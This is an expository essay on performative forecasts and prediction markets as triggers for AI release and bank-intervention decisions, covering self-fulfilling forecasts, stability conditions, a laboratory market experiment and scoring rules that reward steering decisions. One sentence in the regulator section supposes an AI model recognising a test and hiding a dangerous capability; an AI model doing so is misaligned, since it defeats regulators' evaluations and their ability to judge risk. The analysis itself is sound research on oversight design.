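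Choosing between the two forecasts means choosing whether the model is released. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. In his example, a forecast of 10% would be correct if announced, and so would a forecast of 90%. A forecast of 80% would also be correct, but announcing a slightly different number would lead towards 10% or 90%. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to pick whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the outcome it prefers. He does not object to the answer influencing the founder, since that is why she asked.

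Heitzig's remedy is to have the system report a range, using a fixed rule that fully determines the answer. In the version for intervals, the system starts with the probability that would result if it gave no answer. It then adds every probability that would result from announcing that starting value or any range within the answer so far, fills in the gaps, and repeats until nothing new appears. In the release example, the developer would release the model without a forecast, so the range starts at 20%. Announcing 20% would lead the developer to delay, which would lower the risk to 2%. The range is then 2% to 20%, and grows no further if the developer always either releases or delays. A model with a release risk of 2% would get the single answer 2%. If the developer compares the top of the range with its threshold, as he suggests for safety decisions, it can treat the two models differently.

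However, the range depends on what people would do without a forecast. In the example with the careless rival, a developer that releases by default would get the answer 5%, and one that delays by default would get 15%. Heitzig offers a wider version that includes every self-fulfilling answer, which here would be 5% to 15%. That range covers both possibilities but doesn't show which action leads to which risk.

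### Softening the threshold

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon's result from 1954 suggests removing the jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's argument with a drawing of a square. The forecast runs along the bottom, the resulting risk runs up the side, and the two are equal along the diagonal. A curve drawn from the left edge to the right without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a self-consistent forecast. A hard threshold puts a break in the curve, so it can jump over the diagonal without touching it.

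Suppose the chance of a delay instead rises evenly from 0 at a forecast of 5% to 1 at a forecast of 15%. The developer might draw lots, or forecasters might simply be unsure how it will use its discretion. Between 5% and 15%, the chance of delay is $(p-0.05)/0.10$, and each delay removes 18 percentage points of risk, so

$$f(p)=0.20-0.18\times\frac{p-0.05}{0.10}=0.29-1.8p.$$

Setting $p=0.29-1.8p$ gives $p=0.29/2.8$, or about 10.4%. At that forecast the chance of a delay is about 54%.

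This forecast is correct, but the developer takes much more risk to get it. Under the hard rule, a forecast of 20% would have stopped the release, but now the developer releases a model with a 20% risk almost half the time. The forecast also hardly changes with the danger. For a model with a risk of 50% if released and 5% if delayed, the same calculation gives a self-consistent forecast of 13.2%. The risk if released is two and a half times as great, but the forecast is less than three points higher. A developer who knew the response exactly could work backwards from 13.2% to the underlying risk. In practice, forecasters often disagree by a few points, which would be enough to hide the difference.

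Forecasters also have to find the 10.4%. Suppose they don't know how the developer responds, and simply publish the risk that followed from their previous forecast. If they start at 10%, the forecasts run

$$10,\ 11,\ 9.2,\ 12.4,\ 6.6,\ 17.1,\ 2,\ 20,\ 2,\ 20,\ldots$$

in per cent. The slope of $f$ is $-1.8$, so each update lands on the other side of the correct value and 1.8 times as far away. By the fifth update the forecast has left the range in which the response is gradual, and from then on it swings between 2% and 20%, as it would under the hard threshold. The forecasters started within half a point of the right answer.

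### When repeated updating settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this kind of updating settles. They had in mind machine-learning models that a company keeps retraining on data its earlier models have influenced. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use gives the same model back. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

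$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}<1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by a given amount. The other two quantities describe the loss, which measures the model's errors. A large $\beta$ means that a small change in the data can push the parameters strongly in a new direction, and a large $\gamma$ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum, which keeps the parameters from moving far. Each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times what it was.

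With a single probability and squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal and cancel out, so the condition is that the steepest slope of $f$, ignoring its sign, must be below 1. The softened rule fails because it has a slope of 1.8. A hard threshold fails however small the jump, because the risk changes abruptly between two nearly identical forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an extreme example in which the outcome is certain to be 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

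A developer could satisfy the condition with a more gradual rule. If the chance of delay rises from 0 to 1 over $w$ percentage points of forecast risk, the slope is $-18/w$, so $w$ has to be more than 18. In general, the range has to be wider than the amount of risk a delay removes, so a more effective delay requires a more gradual rule. A rule that ran from 1% to 21% would have a slope of $-0.9$ and a self-consistent forecast of 11%, with an even chance of a delay. Updating would eventually settle there, but each round would remove only a tenth of the error. Halving the error would take about seven rounds, or seven years if each round means waiting a year to see whether a model causes harm.

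Alternatively, the forecasters could update more cautiously. If they move only halfway to each new figure, the sequence under the original softened rule runs 10, 10.5, 10.3, 10.4 and settles almost at once. Smaller steps help here because the forecast is self-defeating, so full steps overshoot. Near an unstable self-fulfilling forecast like Heitzig's 80%, they would only slow the drift away from it. Forecasters who already know the response can skip the updating and solve $p=f(p)$ directly.

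That is easy with one number but hard with many connected forecasts. A regulator would face the hard case if it asked about many kinds of disaster and its response to one forecast affected the others. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that just above the limit of 1, finding even an approximately stable point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient method is likely to exist. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) has a similar limit for prediction intervals, with an impossibility result once the sensitivity reaches 1. Reporting an interval is therefore not enough to solve the problem when the response to the forecast is strong.

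### What a valid forecast leaves out

Real decisions often break these conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. A later paper by Farina and Perdomo, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), calls the usual restrictions on how predictions influence outcomes "patently false in practice".

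However, Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can efficiently produce valid forecasts without any such restriction, however outcomes respond to them, even if outcomes jump at a threshold. By "valid" he means that the forecasts pass a set of checks chosen beforehand. The simplest check is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. Others repeat this comparison for particular kinds of case or give more weight to some forecasts than others. The forecaster may have to choose at random between several forecasts.

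In the release example, a forecaster could publish 10% in four cases out of nine and 10.01% in the other five. The developer releases the model in the first group, where the risk is 20%, and delays it in the second, where the risk is 2%. Overall, harm follows in

$$\tfrac49\times20\%+\tfrac59\times2\%=10\%$$

of cases, which matches the average forecast almost exactly. Anyone who sorted the cases by the second decimal place would see that the two forecasts were badly wrong in opposite directions. But the guarantee covers only checks that change smoothly with the forecast, and these treat 10% and 10.01% as practically the same.

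The developer learns very little from such forecasts. For the more dangerous model, with risks of 50% and 5%, the forecaster would publish 10% one time in nine and 10.01% the other eight times. Both models always get a forecast of about 10%, and the forecaster's random choice determines whether each is released. The forecasts are valid, but they are distorted for use as a trigger.

Perdomo acknowledges this limitation and gives an example in which the outcome is always one percentage point more likely than a forecast of 50% or less, and one point less likely than a higher forecast. Valid forecasts stay close to 50% and explain none of the variation in outcomes, with an average squared error of about 0.25. A forecaster who always said 0% would make the event rare and have an error of 0.01. Stability has the same weakness. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because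 the data from a stable model never show that another model would have done better.

Farina and Perdomo show that many ordinary learning methods reach a randomised form of stability by themselves. In the release example, one such method is to forecast the share of earlier cases in which harm followed. The forecast tends to fall when it is above 10%, because the developer delays, and to rise when it is below 10%, because the developer releases. As long as the 10% threshold lies between the two risks, the forecast stays near 10% in the long run.

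AI developers may also make too few releases for long-run guarantees to help. Perdomo's bound on the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so after 100 cases it is still at least ten percentage points, as large as the threshold itself. Farina and Perdomo's later method needs far fewer model changes, which helps a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. A developer with a handful of major releases and perhaps no catastrophes has far less data and far fewer deployments than such a platform.

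### Forecasting harm given release

The obvious remedy is a conditional forecast like those Abaluck proposes, in this case the probability of harm if the model is released. In the first example this is 20%, and it is still correct after the developer delays, so there is no need to update it or to draw lots. A model with a 2% risk of harm if released gets a forecast of 2%, so the developer can tell it apart from the riskier one.

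Adding a forecast of harm given delay also solves the problem in the example with the careless rival. Forecasters would report a 5% risk of harm given release and 15% given delay, so the developer could see that a delay would make things worse. The developer needs both figures because, if the risk given release were 12%, a rule based only on that figure would cause a delay and raise the risk to 15%.

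Boeken and colleagues prove that, if one knows only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only under certain conditions. Roughly, these are that the forecast can affect the harm only through the action, and that nothing else influences both the action and the harm. Their example is the climate projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which give future temperatures for stated levels of emissions. The projections may change how much countries emit, but not how much a given amount of emissions warms the planet.

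Heitzig also considers asking how likely an event would be if nobody read the answer. He objects that the person asking will read it, so the answer describes a situation that person will not be in. This is a good objection for the founder, who wants to know how her company will actually do. It matters less for a developer, which wants to know what it would risk by taking no precautions. Asking about release is still better, because that question states the action, so forecasters don't have to guess what the developer would do without a forecast.

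Conditioning the forecast on release may not be enough, though, because publishing the forecast can itself change the risk given release. A published forecast that a model is likely to enable cyberattacks could prompt hospitals and banks to strengthen their defences before the model is released, or it could alert criminals to what the model can do. Suppose defenders respond only to forecasts above 10%, and their response lowers the risk given release from 20% to 8%. Any forecast above 10% would then make the risk 8%, and any other forecast would leave it at 20%, so again no forecast can be correct. Forecasters could also condition on the defenders' response, but they would then need a separate forecast for each combination of release and defence.

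Even without the loop, harm given release can differ from the harm that release would cause if developers tend to release models in safer circumstances. The forecasts are also harder to check. Boeken and colleagues distinguish between being correct about actions that people might take after seeing the forecast and being correct about actions they will then certainly not take. After a forecast of 20% given release, the developer delays, and nobody finds out what the release would have done. This makes it harder to reward forecasters for accuracy. And if forecasters put the risk of releasing a harmless model at 20%, the developer would delay it every time, and no outcome would reveal the mistake.

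## When market prices already include the expected response

Even if traders know how risky an AI model is, a regulator may be unable to infer that risk from the market price. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if someone uses a new model to cause a serious incident within a year, and a regulator checks its price before deciding whether to allow the release. One model has a 40% risk that a delay would cut to 5%, and another has a 5% risk without a delay. As with the forecasts in the earlier example, the price would be 5 cents for either model if traders expect the regulator to delay only the dangerous one.

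Many other pairs of models cause the same confusion. Suppose a delay always cuts the risk to an eighth of what it was, and the regulator wants to delay every model with an underlying risk above 20%. If traders expect the regulator to succeed, the price rises with the risk up to 20 cents, drops to 2.5 cents just past the cutoff, and then climbs to 12.5 cents for a model that would otherwise be certain to cause an incident. Every price between 2.5 and 12.5 cents fits two models, one that the regulator should delay and one that it should release. Prices above 12.5 cents belong only to models that it should release, so a regulator that took the highest prices as signs of the most danger would pick the wrong models.

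### How the response enters the price

Bond and colleagues worked out when a decision-maker can still learn from prices that already include the expected response. Their examples come from finance. A moderate share price may mean either that traders expect the board to replace a bad chief executive, or that the chief executive is not bad enough to replace.

Take a bank and its supervisor. The bank's condition is a number $\theta$, the cash flow it can expect if nobody steps in. Traders know $\theta$ and the supervisor does not. Without intervention the bank's shares are worth $X(\theta)$. Stepping in adds $T(\theta)$ to the cash flow, and helps a weak bank at least as much as a strong one. It also costs the supervisor something, so the supervisor wants to do it only if $\theta$ is below a cutoff, $\hat\theta$. Intervention changes the value of the shares by

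$$U(\theta)=X(\theta+T(\theta))-X(\theta),$$

and traders set the price at

$$P(\theta)=X(\theta)+q(\theta)\,U(\theta),$$

where $q(\theta)$ is the chance that the supervisor steps in when the bank is in condition $\theta$. The supervisor looks at the price, so $q$ depends on $P$, while traders anticipate the supervisor, so $P$ depends on $q$. In equilibrium the two fit together. Every price equals what the shares are worth on average, given what the supervisor will do, and the supervisor makes the best decision it can from the price and its own information.

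The incident contract follows the same equation with the sign reversed, because a delay makes the contract less valuable. If the underlying risk is $r$ and a delay removes seven-eighths of it,

$$P(r)=r-q(r)\times\tfrac78 r.$$

A risk of 40% with a certain delay gives 5%, and so does a risk of 5% with no delay.

A price is monotonic if it moves in only one direction as the bank's condition gets worse. Corrective action breaks this pattern at the cutoff, because a bank just below it gets help and its shares are therefore worth more than those of a slightly stronger bank that gets none. Bond and colleagues point to some evidence of this. DeYoung and colleagues found in 2001 that the debt of weaker banks rose in price after an unexpectedly poor examination, presumably because investors expected supervisors to act. Other researchers found only a weak relation between the price of bank debt and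 risk where governments were more likely to support bondholders.

The problem disappears if intervention lowers the value of the security at the cutoff or leaves it unchanged. A supervisor who sells off a bank's assets in a hurry, for example, may save the depositors but leave less for the shareholders. The share price then falls at the cutoff instead of jumping up, so each condition of the bank has its own price. The supervisor can therefore infer the bank's condition from the price alone. An AI regulator could likewise choose a contract that its decision does not affect, such as one on the model's score in a test held beforehand. The score would be an imperfect substitute for the risk of an incident, but a delay could not change it. A developer's share price might also work, since a delay would normally hurt shareholders, but so much else moves share prices that the danger of one model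 could be hard to detect.

### What the regulator must already know

If intervention raises the security's value, the supervisor needs information of its own. Bond and colleagues give it an estimate of $\theta$ that may be wrong by up to $\kappa$ in either direction. It can make the right decision every time in some equilibrium if

$$\kappa<\frac{T(\hat\theta)}{2},$$

so its largest possible error must be smaller than half the effect of intervening at the cutoff. Two banks that share a price, one needing help and the other not, are at least $T(\hat\theta)$ apart. If the estimate can miss by less than half that distance, it can never fit both.

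In the AI example, a delay at the cutoff lowers the risk by 17.5 percentage points, from 20% to 2.5%, so the regulator's estimates must be accurate to within half that, or 8.75 points. Suppose its tests are always accurate to within 8 points and put a model's risk at 18%. On that evidence alone, the regulator would probably release the model. But the contract trades at about 3.1 cents, which on its own fits a risk of either 3.1% or 25%. The tests rule out anything below 10%, so the risk must be 25% and the regulator should delay.

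The condition allows an imprecise estimate, but the error must have a maximum so that the regulator can rule out some risks completely. If an AI model recognises a test and hides a dangerous capability, the error could be far larger than 8 points, and the regulator would then be most confident in the wrong reading of the price.

When the supervisor's estimate is precise enough, the only equilibrium is the one in which it makes correct decisions. As the possible error in the estimate approaches half the effect of intervention, other equilibria can appear in which the supervisor steps in too often. Suppose traders expect it to help some banks slightly healthier than the cutoff. Those banks' shares rise to the same price as shares of banks slightly below it. Banks with the same price are then closer in health, so the supervisor sometimes cannot tell them apart. When in doubt it steps in, as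 traders expected.

This over-intervention happens with shares, whose value curves upwards as the bank's condition improves. With debt, whose value flattens out once repayment is nearly certain, the supervisor may intervene too rarely. The price of an incident contract is the probability of an incident and has neither kind of curve, so this source of error may matter less for AI.

Once the supervisor's error can exceed half the effect, no equilibrium gives the right decision every time. With still larger errors, when $\kappa>T(\hat\theta-2\kappa)/2$, no equilibrium exists. The proof is short for a supervisor that knows only the price. If two banks in different conditions had the same price, the supervisor would treat them the same way, so they would be worth different amounts and could not have the same price. If every bank had a different price, the supervisor would know each one's condition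 and act correctly. But correct action gives some pairs of banks the same price, which is a contradiction.

Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, explains why traders lose money whether they reveal or hide what they know about a weak bank. If they sell its bond cheaply, they reveal that the bank needs help, the regulator guarantees its debts, and they have sold too low. If they trade the bond at a high price, the regulator sees no need to act, and the buyers have paid too much. A lone forecaster facing a hard threshold has a similar problem, but the traders' problem arises even though the regulator thinks carefully about what each price means.

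Bond and colleagues interpret the missing equilibrium as a breakdown in trading. A dealer who would lose money at any price stops quoting one. This happens for banks near the cutoff, where the supervisor most needs help. The absence of a quote is still somewhat informative, because it suggests that the bank is near the cutoff.

Bernanke and Woodford had noticed that monetary policy might have no equilibrium for this reason. If a central bank reacts to private forecasts so well that inflation is always 2%, accurate forecasters will always predict 2%, and the bank will have nothing to react to. Siemroth shows that random trading can restore an equilibrium in their setting when forecasts come from a market. If some people buy and sell for unrelated reasons, the price no longer reveals everything informed traders know, so they can still profit from their knowledge, and their trades move some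 of it into the price.

### A laboratory test

Banks can issue bonds, known as contingent capital, that convert into shares when the bank is in trouble. Several economists have proposed making the conversion automatic once the bank's share price falls below a set level, because accounting figures often lag behind its real condition. Sundaresan and Wang proved that such a trigger can leave the shares with no correct price, or with more than one. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) tested this result and one by Bond and colleagues on 424 students in 34 sessions.

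Ten students in each session traded an asset with an underlying value between $2 and $8. (These were laboratory dollars, worth about eight US cents each.) Conversion was the right decision if the value was below $5. It added $2 to the asset's value under one condition and removed $2 under another, since conversion can favour either the existing shareholders or the bondholders. The experimenters compared three regimes:

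- Under a fixed trigger, conversion followed automatically if the median trading price was below $5.
- Under a regulator, three further students saw the median price and each decided whether to convert. A random draw determined whose decision took effect. Each earned $10 for a correct decision.
- In the prediction-market regime, traders first bought and sold tickets that paid $1 if the regulator converted. Traders and regulators then saw the ticket price.

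Suppose the asset is worth $3.50 and conversion adds $2. Under the fixed trigger, traders who expect conversion should pay $5.50, but that price is above the $5 trigger, so it prevents the conversion. Traders who expect no conversion should pay $3.50, but that price causes the conversion. No price is correct, and the same is true for any asset value from $3 up to $5. A regulator who sees a price of $5.50 also can't tell from it whether the asset is worth $3.50 and traders expect conversion, or the asset is worth $5.50 and doesn't need converting.

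Now suppose the asset is worth $5.50 and conversion removes $2. If traders expect no conversion, they pay $5.50 and none occurs. If they expect conversion, they pay $3.50 and set off the trigger. Both prices are self-fulfilling, but only the higher one leads to the right decision. A regulator who understood the market could avoid the mistake, because a price of $3.50 must come from an asset worth $5.50. If the asset were worth $3.50, traders would expect conversion and pay only $1.50.

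In rounds where no conversion was possible, prices missed the asset's value by 14 to 28 cents on average. With conversion, the largest errors occurred near the $5 cutoff. The table's price error is the average distance between the median price and the correct price if conversion happened only when it was right.

| Effect of conversion and underlying value | Measure | Fixed trigger | Regulator | Regulator with prediction market |
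|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $2; value $4.40–$4.99 | Price error | $1.63 | $1.51 | $0.77 |
| | Wrong decisions | 58% | 34% | 8% |
| Adds $2; value $5.00–$5.59 | Price error | $0.16 | $0.21 | $0.42 |
| | Wrong decisions | 8% | 50% | 50% |
| Removes $2; value $5.00–$5.59 | Price error | $0.67 | $0.94 | $0.96 |
| | Wrong decisions | 67% | 45% | 39% |

The fixed trigger did worst just below the cutoff when conversion added value. An asset worth $4.70 before conversion should have traded at $6.70, but prices in this range averaged about $5. The trigger could lead to the right decision only if the price was wrong, because a correct price would have been above $5 and blocked the conversion.

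Replacing the trigger with a regulator changed where mistakes occurred but did not clearly reduce them. When conversion added value, regulators made fewer errors than the trigger just below $5 but got half their decisions wrong just above it. They also erred 12% of the time for values from $5.60 to $6.99, where the fixed trigger made no mistakes. When conversion removed value, Bond and colleagues' theory predicted that regulators would do well, but many seem to have converted whenever the price was below $5, as the trigger would have done.

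The prediction market helped regulators most when the right decision was already fairly clear. When conversion added value, ticket prices averaged 77 cents for assets just below the cutoff and 14 cents for those worth between $5.60 and $7. For assets just above the cutoff, they averaged 52 cents, which did not help regulators, and the error rate stayed at 50%. When conversion removed value, ticket prices for assets just above the cutoff averaged 62 cents, which pointed towards the wrong decision.

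Some of these mistakes may have come from the experiment's design. To give the students a reason to trade, Davis and colleagues made the asset worth 60 cents less to four of the ten, and nobody knew which group they were in. A trader whose own value was $4.80 could not tell at first whether the underlying value was $4.80 or $5.40. This would make prices near the cutoff confusing even if conversion did not affect them. Mistakes near the cutoff also tend to do the least harm in practice, since a regulator with a cutoff of 20% does little extra harm by releasing a model with a risk of 21%. The regulators' mistakes further from the cutoff are more worrying, though they were less common.

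The students acting as regulators had no information of their own about the asset. The experiment therefore shows how badly a regulator can do with prices alone, but it does not test the remedy Bond and colleagues stress most, combining prices with independent evidence.

### Possible remedies

#### Better direct testing

More precise tests help the regulator work out which of two models a price refers to. They may also make the price more informative. In an early version of a later paper, Bond and Goldstein (2011) model traders who dislike risk and each know only part of the truth. If a government uses its own information to partly offset bad news, the traders' bets become less risky, so they bet more heavily on what they know. A regulator that cut back its testing because it had a market could therefore make the market less informative too. Bond and Goldstein find this effect for mild interventions,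 but a strong intervention can reverse it.

#### A market in the decision itself

The experiment's tickets came from a proposal by Bond and colleagues, who prove that if traders can also bet on whether the supervisor will intervene, the only equilibrium is one in which the supervisor decides correctly, however poor its own information. If two banks in different condition have the same share price, traders must expect the supervisor to treat them differently, and the price of the bet shows which decision they expect for each bank.

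For the AI contract, let $Q$ be the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the regulator delays the model. The price equation then gives

$$r=\frac{P}{1-\tfrac78Q}.$$

With an incident price of 5 cents, the underlying risk is 5% if the ticket costs nothing and 40% if it costs a dollar. When the ticket price is close to a dollar, small errors in it change the implied risk considerably. In the laboratory, the ticket price averaged 93 cents for assets worth less than $3, where conversion was clearly right and added value. That price would imply a risk of only 27%. The regulator would still delay at that level, but a ticket price of 80 cents would imply a risk of less than 17%, and the regulator would allow the release.

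The second market also needs an action that everyone can observe. A formal order to delay a model would qualify, but a developer's private decision to hold one back might not, because outsiders often can't tell whether the reason was safety or commercial. Near the cutoff, traders also have to predict what the regulator will do while the regulator waits to see their prediction. The proof assumes that traders solve this problem perfectly, but the students didn't.

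Watching several ordinary securities helps less. Bond and colleagues show that observing both shares and debt removes the equilibria with too much or too little intervention. It does not help when the supervisor's own estimate is too imprecise for any equilibrium to exist.

#### Publishing the regulator's evidence

If a supervisor publishes its estimate before trading starts, traders can predict its decision better. In Bond and colleagues' model, this also removes the equilibria in which the supervisor intervenes too much, but publishing does not help if the estimate is too poor. They warn that banks may be less willing to give a supervisor access if they expect its findings to become public. AI developers might react the same way to a regulator that published the results of confidential tests.

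Later papers differ on whether publication makes prices more informative. In Bond and Goldstein's 2011 model, the government should publish its goals, which makes its actions easier to predict, but should keep its evidence about the firm private if the intervention is mild. Publishing that evidence removes part of the traders' advantage and the protection an independent government decision gave them. Siemroth finds that a policymaker whose actions strongly affect the asset should publish, because uncertainty about what it will do discourages informed trading.

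Siemroth's result seems the better guide for the incident contract, because a delay that removes seven-eighths of the risk is a strong action. The case for publishing the rule itself is even stronger, because if traders do not know whether the cutoff is 10% or 30%, the regulator has to separate their views about the model from their guesses about the rule.

#### Committing to rely less on the price

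Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, conclude that a government sometimes does better by committing in advance to limit its reliance on market prices. In the paper's 2011 version, they reason that if a government responds only to the price, traders who see the price already know what the response will be, so it does nothing to reduce the risk in their bets. If the government also responds to private evidence, its action tends to offset bad news that is not yet in the price, which makes informed trading safer.

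Let $x$ be the fraction of a shock that the government offsets, multiplied by the weight it puts on its own evidence. For small $x$, the effect of real information on the price, relative to that of random trading, is higher than it would be under a purely price-based response by a factor of about

$$\frac{1-x}{1-2x}.$$

If the government offsets 20% of a shock and gives its own evidence half the weight, $x=0.1$ and the factor is 1.125. Putting slightly too much weight on its own evidence barely worsens the government's decisions but already improves the price. Ignoring the price altogether would defeat the purpose, since the government wants a better price only so that it can use it. Bond and Goldstein suggest that an overconfident official might give their own evidence the right amount of extra weight without any formal commitment.

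This argument probably does not extend to a long delay of a dangerous model. In Bond and Goldstein's simulations, the effect holds for interventions that offset up to 30% of a shock, and often for considerably larger ones, but they do not claim that it holds for interventions of any strength. When the response is strong, errors in the regulator's private evidence can become the main risk traders face, and relying more on that evidence would then discourage trading. Bond and Goldstein also find that the advice reverses for actions that make bad news worse, such as closing a weak bank. In those cases, a clear rule based on prices encourages trading.

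Bond and colleagues show that committing to a rule based only on the price can restore an equilibrium when the supervisor knows very little, but the supervisor then has to accept the wrong decision over a range of conditions at least as wide as $T(\hat\theta)$. With the experiment's $2 gain, that range would be at least $2.

#### A more gradual response

Another approach follows from Siemroth's general condition. Roughly, a price can inform a policymaker who has no other evidence if the asset's value, after the policymaker has responded, still moves in one direction as the underlying facts change. Suppose the regulator required safeguards that removed half of the portion of any risk above 5%, instead of choosing between release and a long delay. An underlying risk of 40% would become 22.5%, and one of 20% would become 12.5%. The more dangerous model would always have the higher price, and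 the regulator could calculate the underlying risk from the price.

The drawback is that the regulator would have to tolerate a 22.5% chance of an incident when it could have cut the risk to 5%. This would be a bad choice for a severe harm, but it makes more sense for frequent, limited harms such as fraud, where the regulator can tighten the safeguards later.

### From bank securities to AI incidents

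The basic ambiguity applies to any contract that pays out on an outcome the regulator is trying to prevent. It can arise even when traders are honest and well informed. Bond and colleagues assume that the market knows the bank's condition perfectly and that every price is fair. *Trading for Bailouts* (Ahnert, Machado and Pereira, 2020) points out that Bond and colleagues also leave out the traders' own choices, so large traders who try to influence the decision are a separate problem.

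The assumption that traders know more than the regulator is much weaker for AI than for banks. Bank securities trade constantly, and many investors have studied the banks, but the best evidence about an unreleased AI model is likely to be inside the company that built it. If the regulator can see that evidence and traders cannot, an ambiguous price does little harm, because even a clear one would have added little information. A market is more useful for what the developer doesn't know, such as how well hospitals can defend themselves or whether criminals are interested in the model.

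Thin trading also makes a breakdown harder to recognise. If dealers in a heavily traded bank stock suddenly stopped quoting prices, a supervisor would notice and could draw conclusions. An AI incident contract may go days without a trade for no particular reason. Tetlock and Hahn (2007), in *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers*, show that a decision-maker has reason to subsidise trading in a thin market whose price would help it decide. A subsidy could bring in better-informed traders, but if they all expected the regulator to respond correctly, they would still price both the dangerous and the safer model at 5 cents.

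To infer a 40% risk from a price of 5 cents, the regulator also has to know how much a delay reduces the risk. Bank supervisors can learn from past interventions, and can inspect a bank's books afterwards to see how weak it was. An AI regulator may have only a few delayed models and no incidents to learn from. If a delay removes seven-eighths of the risk but the regulator believes it removes half, then when a delay is certain and the price is 5 cents, the regulator would put the risk without a delay at 10% and wrongly release the model.

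One advantage of incident contracts over bank shares, which exist to raise money, is that a regulator can design them to inform its decisions. *When can decision makers learn from financial market prices?* (Siemroth, 2021) shows that some companies' internal prediction markets penalize traders for revealing what they know, and that a better design can fix this. For AI, the contract could refund every trade if the regulator delays the model. Traders would then price the risk of an incident if the model is released. They could offer 40 cents for the contract on the dangerous model without losing money if the regulator responds by delaying it, but they would not make money from the warning either.

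## How rewarding accuracy can reward steering the decision

Forecasters who know the risks and a developer's rule, and care only about their score, can have a reason to mislead the developer even if they have no stake in its model. If their report influences the decision, it also influences which outcome they have to predict, and some outcomes are easier to predict than others.

In the earlier example, the model has a 20% risk of harm if the developer releases it and 2% if the developer delays it, and the developer delays whenever the forecast is above 10%. No forecast matches the risk it leads to, but some score much better than others. If a forecast of $p$ leads to a risk of $q$, the expected Brier score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, and lower is better.

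| Report | Developer's response | Resulting risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Release | 20% | 0.192 |
| 10% | Release | 20% | 0.170 |
| 10.1% | Delay | 2% | 0.026 |
| 20% | Delay | 2% | 0.052 |

The forecaster's best report is just above 10%, which matches neither of the true risks. The forecaster wants the delay because an event with a 2% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance. So they report the lowest number that still triggers the delay, since that is closest to 2%.

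With safer models, the same incentive produces false alarms. Suppose a delay always cuts the risk to a tenth, and a model has a release risk of 2%. An honest forecast of 2% lets the release go ahead and has an expected score of 0.0196. A forecast just above 10% causes a needless delay, which lowers the risk to 0.2% and improves the expected score to about 0.012. A false alarm gets a better expected score than an honest forecast for every model with a release risk between about 1.1% and 10%, and more dangerous models get the same forecast. A developer therefore couldn't tell a 2% risk from a 60% risk by looking at the forecast, and its 10% threshold would in effect become about 1%.

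The forecaster is overcautious here only because the harm is unlikely. The unavoidable part of the score, $q(1-q)$, is largest at 50%, so when harm is likely, the more predictable outcome can be the worse one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecast of exactly 70% gets the best expected score, 0.13 (lower is better), but it withholds the care, so most of these patients die. Any higher forecast would save most of them but have an expected score of at least 0.41.

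### Why the correct forecast rarely scores best

A gradual response doesn't remove the incentive. If $f(p)$, the risk that follows a report of $p$, changes smoothly, then at a self-consistent forecast the expected Brier score changes with the report at the rate

$$f'(p)\,(1-2p).$$

This is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly 50%. Otherwise the forecaster gains by moving slightly away from the correct number. A small move barely reduces accuracy, since the square of a small error is tiny, but it starts making the outcome more predictable straight away.

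The softened threshold from earlier has a self-consistent forecast of 10.4%, but a forecaster who cares only about the score has no reason to report it. Reporting 10.4% has an expected score of 0.093, where lower is better. Reporting 15% makes the delay certain and has an expected score of about 0.037, so the forecaster will report 15% even though the resulting risk is 2%.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem isn't limited to Brier scores. For every scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty in ordinary forecasting, the paper constructs a mild response with only one self-consistent forecast, and that forecast does not score best. When the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is self-consistent is zero, leaving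 aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

The size of the error depends on how strongly people respond. For Brier scores and two outcomes, the error in the best-scoring report, unless it lies at 0, 1 or a kink in the response, is

$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Suppose each extra point of forecast risk lowers the actual risk by 0.2 points, and the best-scoring report is 10%. The actual risk is then 2%, so the report is eight points too high. Even when the actual risk responds fairly weakly to the forecast, the best-scoring forecast of a rare harm can be several times too high.

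In simulations with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found errors of up to 25 percentage points when the outcome's probability moved half a point for each point of the forecast. They then randomly generated 1,000 ways for the probabilities of five outcomes to respond to a forecast, of which 948 gave a result in the time allowed. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the actual probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to wrongly moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases, the error was equivalent to moving about ten points or more. The simulated responses were all linear and weren't based on real decisions, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't estimate how far off a real panel would be.

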